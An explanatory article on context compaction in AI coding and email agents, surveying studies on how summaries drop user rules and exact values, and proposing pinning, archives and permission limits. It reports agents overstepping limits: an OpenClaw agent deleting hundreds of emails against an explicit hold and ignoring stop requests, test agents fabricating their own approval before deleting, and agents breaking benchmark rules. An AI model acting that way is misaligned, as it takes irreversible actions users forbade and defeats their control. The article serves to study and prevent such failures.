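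This difference makes the measured curve harder to interpret. At the lowest limit that Salle and colleagues tested, 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5 times, averaged over three benchmarks. The later measurements therefore probably come mostly from models that omit more rules, and part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may reflect this change in the mix of models. Few runs went past the 28th compaction, so the last figure is also less reliable. To find out how long a rule will last, a builder needs to test the model that will write the summaries.

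Some agents broke the rules, but they started before the first compaction, so the rules' absence from the summaries can't explain why they began. Breaking the rules may even have led agents to omit them, since an agent already copying the original program may be less likely to restate the rule against copying.

### When loss speeds up

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, found the opposite departure from the formula. They placed 20 project constraints in a simulated 88-turn conversation. Each constraint appeared once and differed from a common default (for example, a retry limit of 7 instead of 3). They then had a model summarise the conversation, added more work, and repeated the process.

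Averaged over five runs, 91% of the constraints were still correct after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three. If each compaction had preserved 91% of the constraints that were still correct, 75% would have remained after the third. Instead, the second compaction preserved 68% and the third 74%.

The summaries also got shorter relative to the history. The total compression ratio rose from 9 to 1 at the first compaction to 17 to 1 and then 31 to 1. If these ratios refer to the original 23,000 characters, the final summary had about 740 characters, or 37 for each constraint. One of the constraints, "p95 latency SLA is 73ms, not the default 100ms", is 46 characters long. The test therefore can't separate the effect of repeated summarising from the effect of having less room. It shows that p depends on how much space a summary has for each detail. That space shrinks as a task goes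 on if the summary stays the same length.

According to Zahn and Chana, the model replaced lost constraints with common defaults and gave no sign of doubt. In a separate test, they compressed 2,000 facts about drugs once and then asked the model about 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and said it lacked the information for the other 12. The direct questions evidently helped it notice what was missing. But when an agent writes code, nobody asks it for the retry limit each time, so it fills in the usual number.

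Zahn and Chana propose a rival way to store facts, which scored 100% in these tests. Some of their results are also hard to reconcile. In the test on drug facts, Claude recalled 40% after compression of about 37 to 1, but when the test was repeated with several models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled none after compression of only 5 to 1. The decline over three rounds is more credible than the exact percentages.

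### When one rewrite destroys almost everything

Loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this context collapse and gives an example from Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model keeps a document of useful strategies and rewrites it after each task. The test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the document had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the document in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any document.

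This single case doesn't show how often such collapses occur, but it does show that an average survival rate can be misleading. A harness that loses a tenth of its details at every compaction and one that loses everything at one compaction in ten both keep an average of 90% per compaction. A short test would probably reveal the steady loss but could easily miss the sudden one. A harness can guard against a collapse of this size by comparing the lengths of the old and new summaries before it discards anything.

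### Rewriting without compression

Repeated rewriting changes details even when the text doesn't have to get shorter. An earlier study, *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), had small language models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After Llama-3.1-8B had translated it into Thai and back twice, the damage was "up to £50,000". After ten rounds, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000, and after 100, that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation.

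The number 50,000 appeared in every printed version, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, and its currency changed from pounds to dollars. A check that looked only for the string "50,000" would have found no error.

Mohamed and colleagues also measured what share of the claims in each text agreed with the original. When two models passed the texts through four other languages in each round, the share was 5.4% after ten rounds and 4% after 100. As in ProgramBench, most of the loss came early. Translation through French caused much less loss. Rephrasing in English also lost facts, but more steadily.

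The rates don't transfer to a current agent because these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that usually run coding agents, and because compaction doesn't involve translation.

A stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any details slowed the drift. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, also slowed it. At a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds of French translation and then stayed level, perhaps because the model had reached a wording it could reproduce. A summary is less likely to settle this way because each compaction adds new work to it.

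### When an agent keeps rewriting its lessons

An agent's notes can degrade in the same way as its summaries. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that turn records of past tasks into general lessons and revise those lessons after each new task. Most of its experiments measure whether the lessons help an agent solve problems, so they are indirect evidence about the loss of exact details.

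In the clearest experiment, GPT-5.4 first solved 19 out of 19 puzzles without any memory. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. The researchers then gave the model the same puzzles one at a time with their correct solutions, and had it update the lessons in its memory after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. The source material contained no errors, so the updates must have caused the decline.

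The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, though not on every attempt. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5% after ten. The 58.5% may overstate the model's accuracy without memory, because the researchers chose puzzles it had already solved that way, so the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% is the safer comparison.

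Newer models also declined when they had full control over their memory and could inspect, revise or delete any entry.

| Model | Without memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Part of each fall from the best score is probably chance, since the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. But two of the four models ended up scoring lower than they had without memory, and GLM 5.2 ended up scoring the same. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher with its notes than without them.

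A longer prompt doesn't explain the decline. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points. Starting with good lessons also did little to prevent the decline. In a simulated household, GPT-5.4 wrote the first set of lessons and the much smaller GPT-5-nano made the later updates, and the lessons became less useful to all three models that relied on them. Using a cheaper model for later compactions could therefore save money but make the memory less useful.

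### What limits the drift

#### Summarising from the originals

A harness can have the model write each new summary from the stored originals instead of from the last summary. A mistake in one summary then cannot spread to the next, because the model's input doesn't include the earlier summary.

In the 19-puzzle experiment, when GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all the puzzles in one update, it still solved 100% of them after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. In the simulated household, updating in batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than a single update from the same records.

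Summarising from the originals every time takes more tokens as the task gets longer. At turn 162, the migration agent's harness would have to send turns 1 to 154, which come to 385,000 tokens. Sending the last summary and the turns since then would take about 130,000. By the tenth compaction, around turn 519, the originals would come to almost 1.3 million tokens, too many for a 1-million-token context window. A 3,000-token summary also has to leave out more when it covers ten times as much history, even if every sentence in it comes straight from an original.

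#### Appending instead of rewriting

The harness can also summarise each stretch of work once, from the originals, and keep that summary unchanged. It then adds new summaries after the old ones. Ten summaries of 3,000 tokens each would take up 30,000 tokens, a fifth of the migration agent's limit.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested several ways of updating memory with GPT-5.4 on a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles. They kept the puzzles in the same order each time and varied only which changes to the memory were allowed.

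| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only added entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted entries, but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the full records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

The paper describes rewriting as the most damaging single step. But banning rewriting while leaving the old entries in view recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the worst and best results. Hiding the old entries as well recovered another 20 points. The model was apparently repeating or building on earlier mistakes even when it could not edit them. For compaction, this suggests that the model summarising turns 53 to 103 should not see the summary of turns 1 to 52, although it may then miss connections between the two sets of turns. Even the best form of appending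 scored 6.6 points below the full records, because writing an entry for the first time already loses some information.

*Agentic Context Engineering* proposes a similar remedy for context collapse. A model writes short new entries, each with its own identifier, and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no model rewrites the whole document. With a warm-up on training tasks, this method averaged 59.5% across AppWorld's four scores, which include harder tasks, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet and 42.4% without memory. Without the warm-up, it averaged 56.1%. The method also adds a separate step for reviewing mistakes, so appending entries may account for only part of the improvement.

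The method doesn't prevent drift completely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested it alongside six other published memory systems, and all seven declined from their best score in at least one setting. The method also removes entries that a similarity measure treats as duplicates, which is risky for exact values. Zahn and Chana found that sentences that differed only in details such as the date and the measured value scored above 0.97 out of 1 on a common similarity measure. Two load tests with p95 values of 483 ms and 438 ms could easily look like duplicates. A harness should merge entries that contain numbers only if the numbers match.

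#### Compacting less often

Fewer compactions mean fewer chances to lose a detail. Salle and colleagues counted them at several limits.

| Model | Compactions per run at 160,000 tokens | Compactions per run at 380,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |

The average for GPT-5.3-Codex at the lower limit is uncertain, because a few very long runs dominate it. But for all three models, slightly more than doubling the limit cut the number of compactions to about a seventh or less. Task scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed with the limit, so a builder who looked only at scores would see no reason to raise it.

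Zhang, Lin and colleagues offer more direct evidence from notes. Agents that could choose between keeping full records and turning them into lessons mostly kept the records, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons at every step. Disabling lessons altogether worked as well as giving agents the choice.

The benefit of a higher limit for compaction is still an inference, because Salle and colleagues do not break down the missing rules by limit. A higher limit also means that each summary has to cover more text, which could reduce the share of details that survive it. A higher limit does not help preserve the details that the first summary drops, which in ProgramBench included almost a third of the rules.

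## Deciding what must survive word for word

Compaction exists to free space, so a harness can't keep everything word for word. But a developer can decide beforehand which kinds of material the harness should carry over unchanged and which can be paraphrased in a summary.

### A sorting procedure

Three questions are enough to sort most material:

1. Does later use need the exact form?
2. Can the agent recover it from somewhere else?
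3. What does an error cost?

Exact form matters if the agent will have to obey the text, type it into a command, search for it or compare it with a limit. A progress report needs only a summary, such as "the load test went well."

A second source, such as an unchanged file, helps only if it holds the same version. Rerunning a load test doesn't recover the original results. The agent also needs a reason to look. If a summary includes a lock timeout but not its error code, the agent can see that the code is missing and search for it. If the summary omits the ban on early writes, the agent has no reason to search, because nothing in the summary shows that a ban existed. An archive is therefore much more useful for recovering error codes than for recovering prohibitions.

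The harm an error does depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it. Reading the wrong file wastes a minute, while writing to a billing table too early could take days to repair.

Depending on the answers, the harness can treat the text in one of four ways. It can pin the text, which means copying it unchanged into every new context window without passing it through the summariser. It can archive the original and put a pointer (an identifier that leads back to it) in the summary. It can drop the text and let the agent fetch it again from the workspace. Or it can let the summariser paraphrase it.

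The table applies the questions to the migration agent. The examples that have not appeared before are also invented.

| Material | Exact form needed? | Recoverable elsewhere? | Cost of an error | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User instruction: "Show me each script before you run it" | Mostly; "each" and "before" matter | No | The user loses control of the work | Pin |
| Prohibition: "Do not write to billing_ledger before 18:00 UTC" | Yes | No, and nothing prompts a search | High, hard to undo | Pin, with the date |
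| Identifier: billing_ledger, shard 7 | Yes | Usually, from the database's own lists | High if the agent changes the wrong object | Copy exactly into the summary, and check before use |
| Measurement: "7 of 50,000 requests failed" | Yes, if there is a limit to meet | No, a new test gives new numbers | A wrong decision to release | Archive with a pointer; pin the line once a limit is known |
| Error message: "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7" | Yes, for searching | Perhaps, from a server log | Hours spent on the wrong cause | Archive with a pointer |
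| File contents: the current migration script | Yes, when editing | Yes, while the file is unchanged | Low | Drop, and keep the path |
| Reasoning: why the agent chose small batches | No | No | The agent may retry a rejected plan | Summarise the decision and the reason |
| Search result: a manual page on lock timeouts | Rarely | Usually, by searching again | Low | Summarise, and keep the address |

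The treatments are defaults that a later event can change. Once the user mentions the limit of 5 failures, the load-test result becomes a reason to stop the release, so the harness should pin that result.

### What agents could afford to lose

Agents can finish many long tasks with inexact memories. Salle and colleagues used the same harness to compare five ways of compacting a history at 160,000 tokens. Besides ProgramBench, they used PaperBench, where an agent writes code to reproduce a research paper, and PostTrainBench, where it has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training.

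In the baseline method, the model summarised its own history. The other four methods each changed one thing. The harness cleared old tool outputs, saved the full history to a file and named that file in the summary, deleted the model's older reasoning before the summary, or had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary.

No method beat plain self-summarisation by more than the margin of error on any of the three benchmarks. The clearest differences from self-summarisation were lower scores on PaperBench.

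| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plain self-summarisation | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Old tool outputs cleared | about the same | about the same |
| Full history saved to a file | about the same | about 0.24 |
| Older reasoning deleted | 0.43 | about the same |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same with every method. Each score comes from two runs on each of three papers, so chance may explain part of these drops, including GPT-5.3-Codex's drop with the saved file.

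The saved file contained every message and tool output, but it didn't raise any scores. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, in which the goal never changes and the agent's progress stays on disk as code and results. The agent can re-read those files after a compaction, so the saved history added little. Because the tasks rarely depended on a detail that existed only in the conversation, the result is weak evidence against archives in general.

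Other tasks require more of the exact input. In work that Salle and colleagues cite, a GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a set of web research questions, but 0.1 on a test where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

The reasoning result also supports distinguishing paraphrasing from deleting. GPT-5.4's score fell 16 points when the summariser's input left out the older reasoning. A model's reasoning doesn't need to be kept word for word, but a summary probably has to record why the agent made its decisions.

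Task scores also don't measure how an agent reached its result. When Salle and colleagues gave a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, the average fell from 0.03 below the task mean in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with 32 or more compactions, while the ordinary scores stayed roughly level. Compaction may not be the cause, because runs with many compactions are also longer, which gives an agent more time to break a rule.

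### What summaries of real sessions left out

People add instructions as they work, and most of those instructions exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues therefore examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and then judged whether the next summary still conveyed each one.

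The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, but the losses were uneven. They left out 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build. They left out 35.9% of process instructions, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as an order not to touch a particular file. The sample contained only 39 process instructions, so their true loss rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. A second, stricter model put the overall loss at 24.5%, but it also found far more losses among process instructions and scope exclusions than among feature requirements.

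Models omit rules about what an agent must not do, even when the summary prompt asks for constraints. Salle and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent can keep working without knowing those rules. A feature requirement, by contrast, often leaves a trace in the code, and the summariser needs the requirement to describe the next step.

Exact values, such as port numbers and file paths, were a separate category. The summary left out only 5 of the 42 that came up again after the compaction. But the agent contradicted 8 of the 37 that the summary kept, so including a value in the summary did not guarantee that the agent would use it.

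The omissions may have led agents to break more constraints, but this is less certain. After the compaction, agents broke 7 of the 24 omitted constraints that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Another 24 omitted constraints never came up again, so omitting them did no harm.

ProgramBench shows a similar difference, which could also be due to chance. Agents later broke a rule in 0.6% of cases where a summary had omitted it and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it. The paper's main text says that rule-breaking began before the first compaction, but its appendix shows that this was true mainly of Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex broke rules in 21 runs, and the rule-breaking began that early in only one of them.

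### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she wrote that the agent removed hundreds of emails and carried on when she told it to stop, until she ran to the computer and killed its processes. She said the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction".

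This explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's own account. The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it, but this proves little because her question had just repeated the rule. A leftover instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had deleted all the ones she could find in the agent's files before the incident, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she may have missed something.

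Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an inbox of 460 emails. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Pi's summary prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not act until told to. They ran the agent 20 times, each time up to its first compaction, then continued each run with five different messages, such as "Continue", none of which approved a deletion.

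No agent deleted anything before the compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the instruction. Agents deleted emails in 37% of the sessions where the instruction was missing and in 8% of those where it survived. The 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate runs would. Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the instruction, although Pi's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences.

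### How often a summary keeps a rule

Wang and colleagues call an instruction of this kind a side constraint. It governs how the agent carries out a task and applies until the user changes or withdraws it, or its scope ends. They wrote 15 side constraints, including a request to draft emails but let the user send them. They assembled 150 long histories, 50 of each of three kinds, and tested every constraint in every history by adding it to the first user message. Another model then judged whether the substance of the constraint survived compaction.

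On average, 17% did across eight setups, including two that used no summary and kept almost nothing. Results for individual summarisers range from 0% to 98%.

| Summariser | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

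The chat histories were about 220,000 tokens long for GPT-5.4-mini and 100,000 for gpt-oss-120b. Each one was many separate conversations joined together, so a rule from the first message may have looked irrelevant by the end.

These rates are far below the 81% from real coding sessions. Smaller models wrote the summaries, with an average compression of 182 to 1, and many of the planted rules were unrelated to the surrounding work. But when the researchers tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

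Rules survived more often the later they appeared in the history. With gpt-oss-120b and Pi's prompt on the tool-use histories, a rule survived 36% of the time at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the summary request, which comes after the history. The migration agent's ban, stated at turn 3, is near the start, where rules survived least often.

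Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the survival rate for rules at the start to 59%. Compacting twice as often would not necessarily help, because a rule with a 59% chance of surviving each compaction has about a 35% chance of surviving two.

Wang and colleagues also added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt that asked for every lasting constraint, with its conditions and details. On the chat histories, the share of rules that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A builder should include such a sentence because it takes almost no effort to add, but most of the rules still disappeared.

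### Pinning

Pinning removes the summariser's choice. The harness keeps selected text in a separate list, leaves that list out of the material it asks the model to compress, and adds it unchanged to the new context window:

Ĥ = LLM(H ⊕ p) ⊕ S

This is the earlier formula for compaction with the pinned text, S, added after the summary. No model rewrites S, so it is the same after thirty compactions as after one.

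Users can already do something similar by hand in Claude Code by putting text in the root CLAUDE.md file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that Yue had typed her rule into the chat instead of OpenClaw's MEMORY.md file, whose text survives compaction.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect of pinning on seven models. Each task gave the agent a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then ordinary work, and then a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for a violation. Each model attempted each of the nine tasks three times in every condition.

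| Condition | Violations, all models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% | 33–63% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% | 0% |
| Rule given, then compaction | 30% | 0–59% |
| The same, with the rule pinned | 0% | 0% |

The pinned rule took about 47 tokens. In a larger run with five of the models, pinning gave 0% again, and the upper bound of the 95% confidence interval was 1.4%.

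A further test shows that omitting the rule caused the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule when its context included it, even in a longer uncompressed history. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, the violation rate returned to 0%.

Compaction raised violations by only 6 percentage points for general safety norms that models follow without being told, such as not revealing someone's social security number, but by 50 points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit of $100. The migration agent's ban is of the second kind, since a model would not have learned in training to avoid billing_ledger before 18:00.

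Pinning could also have made the agents too cautious, so Chen tested seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. Agents completed these 99% of the time with the rule pinned and 90% of the time with the rule in the full history.

The 30% violation rate is probably higher than a typical agent's. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and every test ended with a request that tempted the agent to break the rule. When the summaries could be up to 300 words long, 88% of the rules survived and violations fell to 7%. In the real sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, half of the omitted constraints never came up again.

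### The cost in space

Sessions in the SWE-chat sample had about six constraints on average. At Chen's rate of 47 tokens each, pinning them all would take about 280 tokens, less than a tenth of a 3,000-token summary. Agents in Chen's tests never broke the relevant rule, even when it was pinned among 15 others.

By a rough calculation, pinning a prohibition is worthwhile. Going by the SWE-chat figures, a summary has a 37% chance of omitting a scope exclusion, and an omitted constraint has a 50% chance of coming up again. Agents broke omitted constraints about 10 percentage points more often than ones the summary kept. That gives a 1.9% chance (0.37 × 0.5 × 0.10) of a violation that pinning would have prevented. If an early write to billing_ledger cost $1,000 to repair, pinning would save about $19 on average. Sending 47 extra tokens in each of 100 requests, at an assumed $5 per million tokens,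 would cost about 2 cents. The 10-point difference is uncertain, but the pin would pay for itself even if the benefit were a hundredth as large.

For tool outputs, however, the harness should pin only the line that matters, such as the load test's failure count, and leave the full output in the archive. Pinning thirty full outputs of 2,000 tokens each would take up 60,000 tokens in every request, which would defeat the purpose of compaction.

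### Rules that expire

A pinned rule stays in place until something removes it. The ban on writing to billing_ledger has no date, so if the migration continues the next morning, the agent may apply the ban again and wait until evening.

Users also change their minds. Suppose the user writes at turn 90, "Finance finished early, you can write from 17:00." If the harness only adds rules and never replaces them, the agent would see two conflicting times. If the harness failed to recognise the new message as a rule, the agent would see only the old time.

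Wang and colleagues built a tool that collects rules automatically. It adds new rules and skips duplicates, but they don't describe a step for removing a rule the user has withdrawn, so a builder would have to add one. The harness can store each pinned message with its date, turn number, and any end time the user gave. When a later message changes a rule, the harness can pin that message too and mark the old one as replaced. If it is unclear which applies, the agent should ask the user. Having a model periodically rewrite the list would be riskier, because each rewrite could lose a rule.

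### Recognising a rule

Someone or something must first identify a sentence as a rule. Wang and colleagues' tool uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for this. The model reads each user message when it arrives, along with the agent's previous message and the rules already collected, so it only has to search a few sentences for a rule instead of 100,000 tokens. When compaction occurs, the harness adds the list of rules after the summary.

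The tool caught 93.7% of the planted rules in the tool-use histories, 95.1% in the research histories and 90.3% in the chats. It did worst on rules about actions, such as bans on sending messages without approval, catching 88.2% of them on average.

These rates may be too optimistic for ordinary conversation. In the paper's default setup, each planted rule begins with "For the rest of this session", which makes it easy to recognize as a rule. The rates also measure only how many rules the tool caught, not how many ordinary remarks it stored by mistake.

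The tool might also discard the rule in the migration example, "Do not write to billing_ledger before 18:00 UTC", because it concerns the current migration. The small model is instructed to keep a rule only if the rule would clearly still apply several turns later, after an unrelated question, and to discard uncertain cases and instructions that concern only the current task. The tool also reads only what users write, so it would miss a rule in a document that the agent opened.

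For each rule, the tool stores a reworded sentence and a short quotation from the user's message. The reworded sentence can lose a qualifier, as any derived record can. A harness should pin the whole message if it is short, and otherwise pin the quotation with enough surrounding text to include any conditions.

Some rules have no original wording to preserve. If a user rejects three scripts in a row because they lack a rollback step, the agent may infer a rule that nobody stated. Chen excludes such inferred rules from pinning. The agent could propose a wording and ask the user to confirm it, which would create an original for the harness to pin.

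A simpler method is to keep every user message word for word up to a set limit, as Codex reportedly does, which avoids having to recognise a rule when the user states it. This works well when users write little, but a single pasted log could use up the limit, and the harness would again have to choose what to keep.

### When a pinned rule is not enough

Pinning keeps a rule in the model's context, but the model may still break it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues restated Yue's rule in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13 out of 100. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

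Chen's agents did better, probably because each handled a single request. The inbox agents worked through hundreds of emails and had many chances to make mistakes. They also ran on only one open model, and other models might do better.

Even so, a rule near the end of the input seems to work better than one far back in a complete history. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b questions with two possible answers, one of which obeyed a rule. The model chose the answer that obeyed the rule about half the time when it hadn't been given the rule, 59% to 71% of the time when the rule was at the start of the full history, and 93% to 96% of the time when the collected rules were added after a summary. A pinned list may therefore be worth having even when the full history fits in the context window.

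When nobody can undo an error, the harness should enforce the rule that prevents it. The delete tool in the inbox experiment ran without a separate approval step, so the instruction was the only safeguard. In the migration, an administrator could withhold the agent's permission to write to billing_ledger until 18:00 UTC. An early write would then fail, whether or not the agent remembered the rule.

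## Keeping the originals outside the context window

A harness can pin a handful of short rules, but not every test result and error message from a long task. It can instead keep those in an archive and give the agent a pointer to each one. If a summary loses a figure, the agent can use the pointer to recover it.

### Building an archive

The harness does the recording itself, in five steps:

1. When a message or tool output arrives, the harness writes it to the archive before adding it to the context window.
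2. It gives the record an identifier and notes the time, the source and the type.
3. If the output is very long, it saves the full text as a file in the archive's own folder and puts the file's name in the record.
4. At each compaction, it adds the identifiers of the originals to the summary.
5. It gives the agent one tool that opens a record by its identifier and another that searches the archive.

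Suppose each turn of the migration produces two records, such as a tool call and its output. The user's instruction from turn 3 is then r0005, the load-test result from turn 41 is r0082, and the error from turn 58 is r0116. The table shows an invented record for the load test.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identifier | r0082 |
| Time | 7 October 2026, 13:20:05 UTC |
| Source | load-test tool, in reply to call r0081 |
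| Type | tool output |
| Status | original |
| Content | "p95 483 ms at 1,200 req/s, 7 of 50,000 requests failed" |
| Full log | archive/r0082.log |
| Checksum | 5c1e… |

Record r0081 contains the command that started the test, so the agent can also look up which server it tested and with what settings.

The summary from turn 60 could now read "The load test went well, with p95 under 500 ms and almost no failures [r0082]." When the user mentions the limit of 5 failures, the agent can open r0082 and find that there were 7.

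Either the model or the harness can write the pointers. A model can attach one to each sentence, but it may omit some or choose the wrong record. The harness can't determine which record a sentence came from, but it has a list of everything it sent to the summariser, so it can always add a line such as "Covers r0001 to r0104". That range is reliable, but opening every record in it would take 130,000 tokens. A builder can use both kinds of pointer and have the harness check that every identifier the model wrote exists.

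### Four designs

#### MemGPT

The idea goes back to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023), which treated the context window like a computer's working memory and a database like its disk. Its harness saves every incoming message and reply to a database called recall storage. When the window is nearly full, for example at 70%, the harness warns the model to save anything important. When the window is full, the harness removes a batch of older messages and has a model write a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in recall storage indefinitely, and the model can search them there.

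MemGPT also has a confusingly named store, "archival storage". It holds whatever text the model writes to it, so it may contain derived records, while recall storage holds the originals.

Packer and colleagues asked questions about details from five earlier chat sessions. Without MemGPT, the models saw only a summary of those sessions.

| Model | Summary only | With MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
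| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

The test is easier than it looks because all five sessions would have fit in GPT-4's window of 8,000 tokens. Each session had about a dozen messages, so at the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, the five came to about 3,000 tokens. The result therefore shows that searchable originals work better than a summary, but not that they work better than keeping the full text in the context window. GPT-3.5 Turbo's smaller gain also suggests that an archive's usefulness depends on how well the model searches it.

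An agent may never search the archive because it has no indication that an important fact is stored there. Du calls this "memory blindness." It produces no error message, so developers can find it only by keeping detailed logs of what the memory system did.

#### Lossless Context Management

*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) keeps pointers in the context window to reduce this problem. Its harness stores every message and tool result unchanged in a database. When the window fills, a model summarises the oldest block of messages, and ordinary code adds the identifiers of the summarised material. Later, a model can condense several summaries into a higher-level one that points to them. An agent that reads "Load testing is complete" in a high-level summary can follow the pointers to "almost no failures" in a lower-level summary, and then to the original output.

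The agent has three read-only tools for retrieving the originals. One searches the original messages and shows which summary covers each match. Another describes a summary or file without opening it. The third expands a summary into the material it was made from, but only a sub-agent, a helper with its own context window, can use it. The sub-agent reads the long text and reports what it found. This keeps the main agent's window from filling up again, but the main agent has to rely on another model for the exact wording. A builder should therefore have the sub-agent return a quotation with its identifier, so the harness can check the quotation against the record.

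The harness also guarantees that compaction frees space. If the first summary is no shorter than the text it replaces, the harness requests bullet points at half the target length. If that fails too, it cuts the text to 512 tokens without using a model, which would be dangerous in a system with no archive.

Ehrlich and Blackman call the design lossless because every original remains reachable, but they acknowledge they can't guarantee that the agent will look for it. Large files are an exception. By default, the harness stores only the path and a short description of any file over 25,000 tokens, because copying files that are tens of gigabytes would be impractical. If the load test wrote a long log and the next test overwrote it, the first log would be gone. A builder should copy any output that the agent can't reproduce, and store at least a checksum for files too big to copy. The checksum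 will show whether a file has changed, but it can't restore the old version.

*Contextual Memory Virtualisation* (2026) uses "lossless" in a different sense. Its method takes unchangeable snapshots of a session's log, then applies "structurally lossless" trimming to the working copy. This trimming keeps all user and assistant messages but removes raw tool outputs, which would include the load test and the error code.

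Ehrlich and Blackman tested their coding agent, Volt, against Claude Code on OOLONG, a benchmark that requires combining information from all parts of a long input. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6. Volt scored 74.8 on average and Claude Code 70.3. These figures exclude tasks where the model recognised the test data. Including those tasks reduced the gap from 4.5 points to 2.3.

The result is little evidence of how well the archive works. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute Volt's lead to a separate tool that applies the same prompt to every item in a list, so the main model never has to read the whole input. They did not test whether the agent could recover exact wording after compaction. They also work for Voltropy, the company that develops Volt.

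#### Structured Distillation

*Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (Lewis, 2026) uses condensed versions of conversations only to find the originals. Claude Haiku 4.5 condensed each exchange between one developer and Claude Code into a sentence or two about what happened, one technical detail and a few topic labels. Ordinary code extracted any file names. Each entry also pointed to its original conversation and the range of messages it came from. A search compares the query with the condensed entries but returns the original conversation, so a mistake in an entry can keep the search from finding the original but doesn't change the original itself.

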